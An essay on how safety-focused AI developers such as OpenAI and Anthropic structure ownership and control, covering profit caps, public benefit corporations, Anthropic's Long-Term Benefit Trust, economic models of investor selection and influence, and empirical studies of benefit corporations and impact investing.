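# Investor selection and the funding of safety-focused AI companies

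## Company structures, share rights and the two ways investors matter

A few companies that build advanced AI have legally limited what their investors can earn or decide, to protect a mission of developing the technology safely. The two largest are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, opened a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns, and dropped the cap in October 2025 while leaving the nonprofit in control. Anthropic never capped returns, but its charter lets a body of outside trustees elect most of the board.

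A *safety-focused company* is a developer with both a stated safety mission and a binding limit of this kind on its investors. The term is not a judgment of how safe the company's models are. Both companies sell shares to people who want a profit, so it matters who invests on such terms and what those investors then change.

### Why donations stopped being enough

OpenAI's donors gave it $137 million in cash, plus computing credits, according to the history that OpenAI (2024) published when it proposed to change its structure. By 2019 its leaders had estimated that they would need about $10 billion, some seventy times as much, to build an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That estimate now looks small beside the $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure shown in Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder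 control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). Anthropic's share sale that November was the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the $81.3 billion it raised was less than a fifth of the lease total.

Labs need these sums to work at the frontier. Donations could probably have funded a lab that studied only smaller models. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, its founders rejected that course because they believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A company that follows this reasoning needs investors, and its legal form determines much of what they get.

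### From the ordinary corporation to the profit cap

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the profit belongs to the stockholders in proportion to their shares. Stockholders elect and can remove the directors, and as Anthropic notes in the post that introduced its trust, only they can sue directors for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Lawyers dispute whether directors may ever put other people's interests first, but these mechanisms push directors to pursue stockholders' returns.

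In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. According to Gadinis, Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of the company's worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

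A nonprofit has no stockholders, nobody can take its profit out, and its directors usually choose their own successors. It may own a for-profit company, but its share of the earnings must serve its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce that purpose, and OpenAI answers to those of Delaware and California. It is less clear whether anyone else can sue. Musk, who had given a little under a third of OpenAI's early cash, asked a court to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that this left open whether donors to a nonprofit lab have standing (the legal right to bring such a case).

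A nonprofit has no shares to sell, which makes it hard to raise billions of dollars. In 2019, OpenAI therefore set up a capped-profit company, a partnership in which investors and employees held stakes and the nonprofit's board held control (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first round, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion went to the nonprofit. A cap that high reduces an investor's return only if the company is enormously successful.

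The terms on control bound investors from the first day. Investors did not elect the board. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Each investor also signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter, the published statement of its mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". An investor could presumably still sue over a broken contract, but would have had little ground to complain about profit lost to safety.

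### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose stockholders receive the profit and elect the board, as in an ordinary corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, however, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute assigns no weights to the three. In 2026, Delaware's legislature amended only sections 242, 275 and 312 of its corporation law, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), so the PBC provisions are unchanged.

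The duty is less demanding than it sounds because of the standard for judging decisions and the limits on who can enforce it. Section 365 protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested, whereas under OpenAI's 2019 rules a director with a stake could not vote on such a question. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

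Section 367 then limits who may sue. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a PBC in October 2025, when the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That implies a total value of $500 billion, so stockholders of the unlisted company would together have needed about $10 billion of stock to sue. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and at that price roughly 24,100 shares are enough, which a mid-sized charity could afford.

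Only stockholders can sue to enforce the public purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Someone injured by an AI system may have other claims, perhaps for negligence, but cannot sue because the board balanced profit against other interests badly. Neither can a safety organisation or a worried employee without enough stock. The stockholders who can sue are mostly those with the least reason to complain that a company put profit first, and they could just as well sue because the board sacrificed too much profit. Courts would apply the same lenient test to either suit. PBC status therefore mainly permits directors to choose safety at the stockholders' expense, and very little compels them to do so. Anthropic concedes this in the post on its trust, where it describes the form as giving directors legal latitude without making them more accountable to the general public.

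A PBC must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but this disclosure does not fill the gap. The board chooses the objectives and the measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The law professors Fan and Nguyen, who surveyed the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would rather the law required AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

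### A trust that elects directors

If directors answer only to stockholders, one remedy is to create a stockholder who isn't seeking profit. Anthropic did this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The Trust holds a special share, Class T, which lets its five trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Filling one of those seats also requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The share pays them nothing, and the profit goes to the other stockholders. The trustees choose their own successors.

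The LTBT is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees serve a stated purpose and no named beneficiary exists who could sue them for neglecting it. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement instead lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce it. The Trust also appears unable to sue the directors by itself, so the trustees' remedy is to replace directors. Its single share, which it cannot sell and which carries no economic rights, falls far short of section 367's threshold of 2% of the company or $2 million of stock, and the section makes no exception for the Trust.

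A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by the Trust's experimental nature, and its lawyers add that the provision protects stockholders. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, put more weight on the second reason. They call the provision a "kill switch" and trace the need for it to a conflict at both companies. Each raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up, so investors who fear these people will want a way to remove them.

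### Votes, money and the other things investors buy

A share normally carries a claim on profit (its economic rights) and a vote, but a charter can give these to different people. At OpenAI, the Foundation holds 26% of the for-profit company's equity and appoints all of its directors, while Microsoft holds about 27% and appoints none. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that only the Foundation can appoint those directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. Formal control may also mean less if the same people sit on both boards, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the two boards nearly identical in October 2025.

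Anthropic takes the separation further. Its charter has five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profit. Class N shares have the same economic rights as the public's Class A shares but ordinarily no votes, and their holders are mainly strategic investors, that is, companies that also do business with Anthropic. (OpenAI uses the same letter for something quite different, the Foundation's board-electing shares.)

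Before a company lists, investors negotiate their rights one round at a time:

- **Preferred shares** rank ahead of common shares if someone buys the company or it closes. An investor who paid $100 million for them typically gets that $100 million back before common stockholders receive anything, and can usually convert to common shares when those are worth more.
- **A board seat** is the right to elect a director. Anthropic created one for its Series C and later investors at the same time as it created the Trust's share.
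- **A protective provision** requires a holder's consent before the company takes certain steps, such as amending its charter or selling itself. It amounts to a veto, and a small holder can have one. The label needs checking against the text, however: what Anthropic called "protective provisions" in its post on the Trust entitled the trustees only to *notice* of certain actions.
- **A convertible note** is a loan that turns into shares when stated conditions are met. Until then the investor is a creditor and may be able to demand the money back, which can be worth more in a negotiation than a vote.

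When a company's stock rises, the value of what it owes convertible noteholders also rises, and the increase appears in its accounts as a loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to this effect a loss of about $80 billion that Anthropic reported for a half-year in which its cash flow was positive.

Investors can have influence without any of these rights. A cloud company with non-voting shares, for example, may still supply the AI company's computers. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) argues more generally that OpenAI and Anthropic restrained their shareholders but left "superstakeholders", people with large stakes in future profits, free to push both companies towards maximizing profit. If that is right, a list of who can vote will leave out much of the pressure to maximize profit.

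### Selection and influence

Suppose an AI company has promised not to release a model until outside testers have finished evaluating it. The company raises a very large funding round and withdraws the promise six months later. One explanation is that the lead investor made the withdrawal a condition of investing. Another is that the managers had already decided to withdraw the promise, and investors who cared about speed chose this company over its rivals for that reason. An outsider would see the same sequence of events in both cases.

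The first explanation is *investor influence*, meaning the changes investors make to a company after investing or as a condition of investing. The second is *investor selection*, in which investors choose whether to accept a company's terms and the company chooses which investors to accept. The remedies differ, because taking away investors' votes and vetoes might have saved the promise if influence was the cause but would have done nothing if selection was.

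Companies with more experienced venture investors are more likely to go public, which might be because these investors give better help (influence) or because they get the better companies (sorting). *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) separated the two effects with a model of the whole market. It relied on the fact that which investor a startup ends up with depends partly on who else is looking for money or deals at the time, which has little to do with the startup's own quality. The paper found both effects, with sorting mattering almost twice as much as influence. *Venture Capital Contracts* (Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, 2019) also accounted for selection when studying contract terms, since founders of strong companies can presumably refuse terms that weaker ones have to accept. Neither paper measured anything like a safety promise, and there are far too few frontier AI companies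 to repeat the exercise on them. But the size of Sørensen's sorting effect is a good reason not to infer that an investor influenced a company from the order of events alone.

Real cases can also involve both selection and influence. In its 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it then needed, required "conventional equity". Selection occurs when investors turn down a capped return and go elsewhere. If the company then removes the cap to win them over, they have influenced it, even if none of them asked for a board seat. OpenAI's statement is weak evidence on its own because the company was arguing for the change at the time. Contracts that made the money conditional on the change would be much stronger evidence.

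### When a commitment has eroded

A *safety commitment* is a published promise about testing, safeguards, pausing or release that limits what the company may do. A company erodes a commitment when it changes the text to allow something the earlier version ruled out. It can do this by deleting the promise, raising the level of danger that triggers a safeguard, or making a pause depend on whether competitors pause too. A company also erodes a commitment by failing to keep it, even if the text stays the same. Rewording that still rules out the same acts is not erosion, even if the new version sounds much vaguer.

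Changes to profit caps, share classes or board elections should be recorded separately from changes to safety commitments. They alter the structures meant to protect those commitments, but a company could remove its profit cap and still keep every promise about testing, or drop several promises while its governing trust stays in place. The weakening of a commitment also doesn't establish why it happened. A company may loosen a rule because an investor insisted, because a rival was about to overtake it, or because its researchers learned that the old rule tested for the wrong thing.

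## Theory: how restrictions on profit or control could sort investors

Economists developed the relevant models to study nonprofits, start-ups and polluting companies, so the models apply imperfectly to safety-focused AI companies. Together they suggest which investors would accept limits on profit or control, what those investors would ask for in return, and when a company would have to concede to investors' demands.

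### Why nonprofits earn trust but cannot sell shares

For five decades the standard explanation of nonprofits has been Henry Hansmann's theory of "contract failure", according to *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025). The theory concerns buyers who cannot judge what they are getting. For example, a family paying for a relative's nursing care sees very little of it, so the owner of a for-profit home can skimp on care and keep the savings. A nonprofit cannot pay out its profit to anyone, so its managers gain little by skimping and the family has a reason to prefer it. The same restriction keeps a nonprofit from selling shares.

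The premise fits AI fairly well, since customers can't easily check how carefully a company tested a model. OpenAI's profit cap looks like an attempt to keep some of the trust people place in nonprofits while selling something like shares. By Hansmann's logic, the cap alone did little to justify that trust. Until first-round investors had received 100 times their money, they stood to gain from each extra dollar of profit much as they would in an ordinary company, and so did anyone tempted to skimp on their behalf. Any trust before that point had to come from the nonprofit's control.

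The theory also has critics. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the usual comparison between what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain by cheating. Hwang and Lund (2025) say that contract failure only partly explains the spread of nonprofit enterprises. The examples in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* include Carlsberg and IKEA as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, and buyers can judge the quality of beer and furniture for themselves. So customers' trust is probably not the only reason such companies exist, though it may still matter in AI.

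### Control as the price of finance

In Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's 1992 model, a founder with an idea but no money seeks funding from an investor. They cannot write a contract that covers every future event, so they have to agree on who will decide. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about "private benefits", such as satisfaction and reputation, which the investor does not share.

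Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, uses an example of the conflict between a founder and an investor to show why neither should hold control in every case. The founder gets 10% of a project's cash and the investor gets 90%, but continuing the project also gives the founder private benefits worth $100. If continuing loses $200 in cash, the two would be better off overall if the project closed, but the founder would continue because closing would save her $20 in cash and lose her $100 in private benefits. If continuing loses only $80, they would be better off overall if the project continued, but the investor would close it.

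The founder still wants to keep as much control as she can, but the investor must expect to break even. Aghion and Bolton's solution ranks future events by how much harm a purely money-minded decision would do. It gives the investor control in the least harmful events, in as many as it takes to break even. A founder who needs more money relative to expected profit therefore has to give up more control.

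Later bargaining doesn't reliably fix a bad allocation of control. If the founder has control and continuing would lose $200, the investor can pay her to stop, and any amount from $80 to $180 would be acceptable to both. If the investor has control and continuing would lose $80, the founder would have to pay at least $72 to continue the project, but she can't because she has no money, which is why she needed an investor.

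A safety mission can take the place of private benefits in this model. Founders who have sold control over release dates may be unable to pay investors to accept a delay. One large difference is that the benefits of a delayed release go mostly to people outside the contract. Aghion and Bolton's contract is the best one for founder and investor together, without counting the public's losses, so two sensible parties could bargain away a safeguard that the public would have paid to keep.

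Kaplan and Strömberg's study of 213 venture capital investments, which Hart reviews, broadly fits the model. Investors took full control when a company did badly and gave up most of their control when it did very well. Yerramilli (2011) derives a similar pattern, in which managers keep control only after good performance. Kaplan and Strömberg also found that investors had less control in late rounds, which Hart attributes to the company needing less cash by then relative to its future profit. That explanation may not apply to frontier AI, where the need for cash has kept growing. Founders there could have to give up more control in a late round than in an early one, unless expected profit has grown faster than the need for cash.

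### Money that comes in stages

A company that has agreed restrictions with its first investors may later run out of money. *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* (Fluck, Garrison and Myers, 2005) models a start-up that raises money twice and cannot fix the second round's terms in advance. If the first investor declines to invest again, outsiders suspect bad news and stay away. The first investor can therefore dictate the second round's terms, which economists call *hold-up*. The founder expects this and works less hard. For a wide range of inputs to the model, this does so much damage that the investor would do better to provide all the money at the start, even though she could then no longer stop a failing project.

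Competition in the second round solves most of this problem. When new investors join on competitive terms, the founder works harder, and even the first investor is better off despite owning a smaller share of the company. Borrowing doesn't solve the problem, because a lender with the same power can demand a high interest rate.

Fluck and colleagues consider only financial terms, but an investor with this power could also ask for a change to the charter. How secure a restriction agreed in one round is would then depend on the company's other funding options in the next.

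Investors also face a hold-up problem. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) models a founder who can renegotiate the investor's claim downwards once the money is spent. Paying in instalments protects the investor, because the early rounds create collateral for the later ones. Investors in a safety-focused company might have a similar fear, that whoever guards the mission will give up profit once the money is invested.

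Fried and Reiter cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently, the opposite of what the directors had intended.

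An investor with this case in mind will want a discount unless the company offers a kill switch like Anthropic's. But Fried and Reiter identify only two other companies that have ever had such guardians, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to estimate the risk, so investors will reasonably disagree about how large the discount should be.

### Shareholders who value more than money

The models of control and staged finance assume investors who want only money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, drop that assumption. In their model a company chooses between a clean policy and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. A shareholder votes for the clean policy if

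clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the shareholder puts on the harm. Say the clean policy earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage. Voting clean gives up $50 to prevent $60 of harm, so only a shareholder with λ above 5/6 will do it.

Hart and Zingales also assume that people apply this weight only to decisions for which they feel responsible. Someone who would vote for the clean policy will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company, and won't pay extra for shares in a clean one. If that is right, even investors who approve of a safety restriction will pay less for the shares, by the full amount of profit they expect it to cost. Mission-minded investors will pay full price only if they get some satisfaction from owning the company, which Hart and Zingales assume they don't.

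The premise also makes voting rights important. A majority of shareholders with high λ can protect a clean policy only if their shares carry votes. Non-voting shares prevent profit-minded investors from weakening a safety commitment, but also prevent mission-minded investors from defending it. Losing that defense may matter, because Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on social issues, in some cases for actions that may lower a company's market value.

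A takeover can succeed even if most shareholders would have voted against it. Suppose a bidder offers $120 for the clean company, planning to run it dirty, which would make it worth $150. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that one sale won't decide the outcome. Nobody has a matching incentive to pay $150 for a dirty company and run it clean, because it would then be worth only $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They think American takeover law has since weakened it, though it may persist because boards wrongly believe they must maximize share value. Something similar could happen in a private funding round if fifty investors all want to keep the safety restriction, but each signs an amendment removing it on the assumption that one signature makes no difference.

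A founder can resist drift from the company's mission by entrenching a board of like-minded people who pick their own successors. Hart and Zingales warn that this also makes incompetent managers hard to remove. Even investors who fully share the mission might therefore want a discount on the company's shares.

Competition complicates the choice further, because if a company's only rival is dirty and has lower costs, staying clean may let that rival take the market and do more damage overall. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable to do the damage oneself. Anthropic's founders faced a version of this question when they chose to compete at the frontier of AI.

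### An illustration: what a restriction costs

The following company and all its numbers are invented. It has 800 million shares, which investors would value at $100 each if outside trustees did not elect most of its board. Investors differ in the discount they want for accepting the trustees:

| Investors (illustration) | Money available | Discount wanted | Highest price paid | Total available at that price |
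|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-minded backers | $1 billion | none | $100 | $1 billion |
| Long-term funds | $4 billion | 10% | $90 | $5 billion |
| Growth funds | $10 billion | 25% | $75 | $15 billion |
| Conventional institutions | $25 billion | 40% | $60 | $40 billion |

Everyone in a round pays the same price, so the most reluctant investor the company needs sets it. The company can raise $1 billion at the full $100. If it needs $15 billion, only $1 billion of that will come from people who ask for no discount, and it has three options:

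- It can accept a lower price. At $75 it sells 200 million shares, and the new investors own 20% of the company. Without the trustees they would have owned 15.8%. If the trustees never in fact reduce profit, the existing owners have handed the newcomers about $4 billion.
- It can raise less. A $5 billion round sells at $90, but the company must do without $10 billion of computing.
- It can loosen the restriction, for instance by letting a large majority of investors dismiss the trustees. If that halves every discount, the price rises to $87.50 and the gift to the newcomers falls to about $1.8 billion.

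Loosening the restriction counts as investor influence, while keeping it and accepting a lower price or a smaller round is purely selection. Founders would keep the stricter version if they value it at more than the roughly $2.2 billion that loosening it would save.

Suppose a growth fund with $2 billion to invest threatens to leave unless the company dismisses a trustee. At $75 a share, investors were willing to supply exactly $15 billion. To replace the fund, the company must attract conventional institutions by selling every share in the round at $60, giving up about another $3.6 billion. Alternatively, it could raise only $13 billion. The fund's leverage therefore equals the smaller of these two losses to the company, which may still be large.

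Now suppose every group has four times as much money. The company can fill its $15 billion round at $90, with $5 billion to spare, so the same fund's threat to leave has no effect. The company now has more bargaining power because it can choose among investors and turn away any who want the charter changed. This is likely to affect more than the price. In the model in *Private Information and Bargaining Power in Venture Capital Financing* (Koskinen, Rebello and Wang, 2013), the investor's bargaining power also changes how closely the investor's payoff depends on the company's results.

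How easily a company can replace an investor depends on how much money investors are willing to put in relative to the size of the round. If four times as much money is available and the company raises four times as much, $60 billion, the price falls back to $75 and every investor is again hard to replace.

### Customers, staff and founders

The illustration assumes that the restriction does not raise the company's value, but Hansmann's reasoning suggests that it might. Businesses that cannot test a model themselves may prefer a supplier whose board can put safety ahead of profit, and researchers who worry about AI may accept less pay to work there. The trustees would then be a reason to invest.

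This is possible, but the effect has to be large. To cancel a 25% discount, the trustees would have to raise the value of a share by a third, from $100 to about $133, while a 10% discount requires a rise of only 11%. The argument therefore works better for small rounds among sympathetic investors than for very large ones. It also depends on customers believing that the restriction will last, which they have less reason to believe if a clause lets investors remove it.

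Another objection is that the pressure may come from inside the company, from employees paid in equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the Harvard Law Review chapter, counts these employees among its superstakeholders. In the illustration, founders and staff who own half of the existing shares bear half of the $4 billion cost of keeping the trustees, so they have a $2 billion incentive to want looser terms even before any investor asks for them.

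In Hart's example, the founder with a 10% stake accepts a $200 loss to protect private benefits worth $100 to her. Once the loss passes $1,000, her share of it exceeds $100 and she decides as the investor would. So as a company's value rises, it gains more power to refuse investors, but its founders also have more reason to agree with them.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how strong internal pressure can be. According to Fried and Reiter, about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board then reversed its decision. Many employees had money at stake, but they may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly, so the episode shows their power more clearly than their motives. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, which makes it hard to separate inside from outside pressure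 in this case.

### Predictions

If restrictions sort investors in the way the illustration assumes, four things should show up in the records:

1. Early money should come mainly from mission-minded backers, with conventional investors arriving as rounds outgrow what those backers can supply. Conventional investors leading the first rounds on the same terms would count against this.
2. Restricted shares should sell at a discount, and a larger one in bigger rounds if demand stays the same. The discount should be small where investors think the restriction will rarely matter, as with a cap of 100 times their money. Studies of other companies with benefit duties or unequal votes can test this better than a handful of AI companies.
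3. Companies should loosen restrictions when cash is short relative to the willing money, and the change should appear as a condition of the financing.
4. Restrictions should survive when far more money is on offer than the company needs, even if some investors dislike them.

The fourth prediction can't distinguish this account from the claim that safety structures attract capital, since both imply that restrictions will survive when demand is high. But when cash is short, investors who came because of the structure should oppose loosening it, while those who only tolerated it should ask for it to be loosened. If the pressure to loosen it comes mainly from founders and employees, loosening should instead follow rising valuations, and internal documents should show that founders or employees proposed it before any investor did.

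## Statistical studies of benefit corporations, impact investors and unequal voting shares

Several features of safety-focused AI companies are common elsewhere. Thousands of companies have registered as public benefit corporations (PBCs), some venture funds openly pursue a social goal alongside profit, and hundreds of listed companies have sold the public shares with weaker voting rights. Researchers can use these larger samples to test some of the theory's predictions, most importantly that conventional investors avoid companies that may put other goals ahead of profit.

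### Who funds public benefit corporations

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, traced every Delaware PBC that received funding between 2013, when the state introduced the form, and 2019. Excluding one unusually large education company, they found 295 companies that raised just over $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Ten companies received more than half of the money, and the insurer Lemonade received $480 million.

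Most of the leading investors were conventional profit-seekers. Dorff and colleagues could identify the investors in about half of the rounds. When they ranked these investors by the total size of the PBC rounds they joined, nine of the top ten had no social aim, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Seven of the ten most frequent investors were accelerators, which back companies at the very start, and six of those seven were also conventional.

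This counts against the prediction that mission-minded backers invest first and conventional investors follow. But PBC status is a mild restriction, since only stockholders can enforce the duty it imposes. Investors who accept it might still object to a profit cap or to outside trustees.

The size of the rounds gives some support to the idea that investors hold back. For comparison, Dorff and colleagues took the deals that the same investors made with companies that were not PBCs:

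| Stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The gap is by far the widest in later rounds, though the PBC figure there is based on only 75 deals. After controlling for stage, age, industry and year, the odds that the recipient was a PBC were about 15% lower when a round was twice as large. Investors may have been limiting their risk, as Dorff and colleagues suggest, but the companies may also have asked for less money. The data cover the size and timing of rounds but not the contracts, so they don't show whether investors in PBCs demanded extra board seats or vetoes.

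*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), a newer and larger study, found no shortfall. It linked Delaware's register of companies through 2024 to records of venture deals. The average PBC deal raised $20.3 million, compared with $18.8 million for other companies. Both studies can be right, because a few very large rounds can increase the average without changing the median.

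Chen and Mezzanotti's main result is that 11.2% of PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021 raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of other Delaware corporations. The gap narrows to 2.9 percentage points for companies that were PBCs from the start, after controlling for founding year, and to 2.1 points when excluding all rounds that included a specialist impact investor. PBC deals were also more likely to end in a stock market listing than the same investors' other deals in the same industry and year, so investors probably did not make them only for publicity.

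These figures make it unlikely that venture investors avoid PBCs as a rule, but they don't show that becoming a PBC helps a company raise money. Many Delaware corporations never approach a venture firm, and founders who do may be more likely to have heard of the PBC form.

### Whether investors want the form or only tolerate it

Chen and Mezzanotti tested whether investors tolerate the PBC form in order to back the best founders, who may happen to like it. They looked at companies that converted to PBC status after their founding and found 943 conversions, with 372 of these companies also raising venture capital. If investors were merely tolerating the form, most of their money should have arrived after the conversion. Instead, nearly 80% of the conversions came in the same quarter as the first venture investment or later. About 12% came in that quarter, roughly twice the rate in any nearby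 quarter.

Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so they must at least have consented. Some may have proposed it, which would be investor influence in favor of a mission. But the spike could also reflect timing, because a venture round usually requires a new charter anyway, and founders who already wanted PBC status may have waited for the round to adopt it.

Other evidence suggests that investors' preferences matter. A venture firm became about 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year once it had raised a fund with a stated social aim. Chen and Mezzanotti also studied 21 states that restricted public investment funds from weighing environmental and social goals. Public pension funds supply over 30% of American venture capital, so these rules should have made venture firms less willing to back PBCs. After a state adopted them, PBCs' share of venture deals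 there fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%.

That would be a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise, and it shrinks to 0.4 points when the count excludes converted companies and impact-investor deals. State politics could also have discouraged founders directly. Chen and Mezzanotti answer that rules favoring social goals did not have the opposite effect, but by their own account those rules were weaker. The timing still fits an explanation based on investors' moods. New PBC registrations peaked in 2020 at about 1.3% of new Delaware corporations and fell to about 1% by 2023. If the PBC form were simply a better way to run a company, its share should have kept growing.

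### How much return impact investors give up

Impact funds promise their investors a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture funds from 1995 to 2014. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less per year, after controls for industry, region and year. But only about half of the impact funds had return data, and lower returns don't prove that investors agreed beforehand to accept them.

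To learn what investors knowingly gave up, Barber and colleagues looked at their choices. They paired every active investor with every fund raising money in the same year, which made over three million pairs. For each fund they forecast a return from facts investors could have known at the time. They then estimated how much a higher forecast raised the chance of an investment, and how much the impact label raised it. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the price investors put on the label:

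0.591 ÷ 3.354 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentile ranks.

The average investor was therefore indifferent between an impact fund expected to beat 41% of its peers and a traditional fund expected to beat 59%. This is equivalent to giving up 3.7 percentage points of annual return. A second version of the estimate, which used a separate forecast for each type of investor, gave a figure of 2.5 points.

Investors may have mistakenly expected impact funds to do as well as other funds. But those who had already invested in an impact fund, and so had the most opportunity to learn, were especially likely to choose another. The finding conflicts with Hart and Zingales's assumption that people won't pay extra for shares in a clean company. At least some institutions do, though not always out of conviction. American banks, for instance, face regulatory pressure to invest in poorer neighborhoods.

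The sacrifice varied widely by type of investor. Development organizations, public pension funds, and banks and insurers gave up roughly 2.5 to 6.2 points, and foundations gave up little. Barber and colleagues found no measurable sacrifice by endowments, private pension funds, wealth managers, or a group made up of corporations and most sovereign wealth funds. That last group matters for AI because it would include strategic investors. North American investors gave up 1.6 to 2.2 points, while Europeans gave up at least 4.2.

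Legal duties seem to explain part of the variation. Laws that require trustees to put financial returns first, such as the one covering American private pensions, were associated with a sacrifice 4.2 to 6.7 points smaller. Corporate charters that require a focus on profit made no measurable difference.

Such a sacrifice would let a typical impact investor absorb a small expected cost from a safety restriction, but not one as large as the growth funds feared in the earlier illustration. Suppose an investor would normally want 15% a year for five years but accepts 12% because she likes the mission. She can then pay about 14% more for the same expected payout. If she expects the restriction to reduce that payout by a tenth, she will still pay the full $100 for a share. If she expects it to reduce the payout by a quarter, she will pay about $86.

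The calculation assumes that she cares about AI safety as much as impact investors cared about their own causes. Most of the funds in the sample had goals like relieving poverty or financing small businesses, and only 6% focused on information technology.

### Leaving the form and losing the mission

A PBC can turn back into an ordinary corporation if enough shareholders agree. Delaware at first required holders of 90% of the shares to approve a conversion in either direction. It lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, noted that the 2020 change made it easier to convert back and asked what the form was still worth to a listed company if shareholders could abandon it so freely. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, is also doubtful, arguing that limits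 in the statute's default rules undermine a PBC's commitment to its purpose.

Companies have used this freedom less than one might expect. According to Chen and Mezzanotti, no venture-backed PBC that went public had converted back before or around its listing. New investors have the most leverage at those times, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants the form to last. However, it covers few companies, since Fisch and Solomon counted only four listed PBCs in April 2021, and it does not cover what happens years after a listing.

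The shoe company Allbirds, which went public as a PBC in 2021, is an example of a later change. In April 2026 it announced $50 million in financing to become a supplier of computing for AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was also asking shareholders to remove references to its environmental purpose. The announcement doesn't show why. The new financiers may have wanted the removal, or the managers may have seen no point in keeping a conservation goal in a company that rents out chips.

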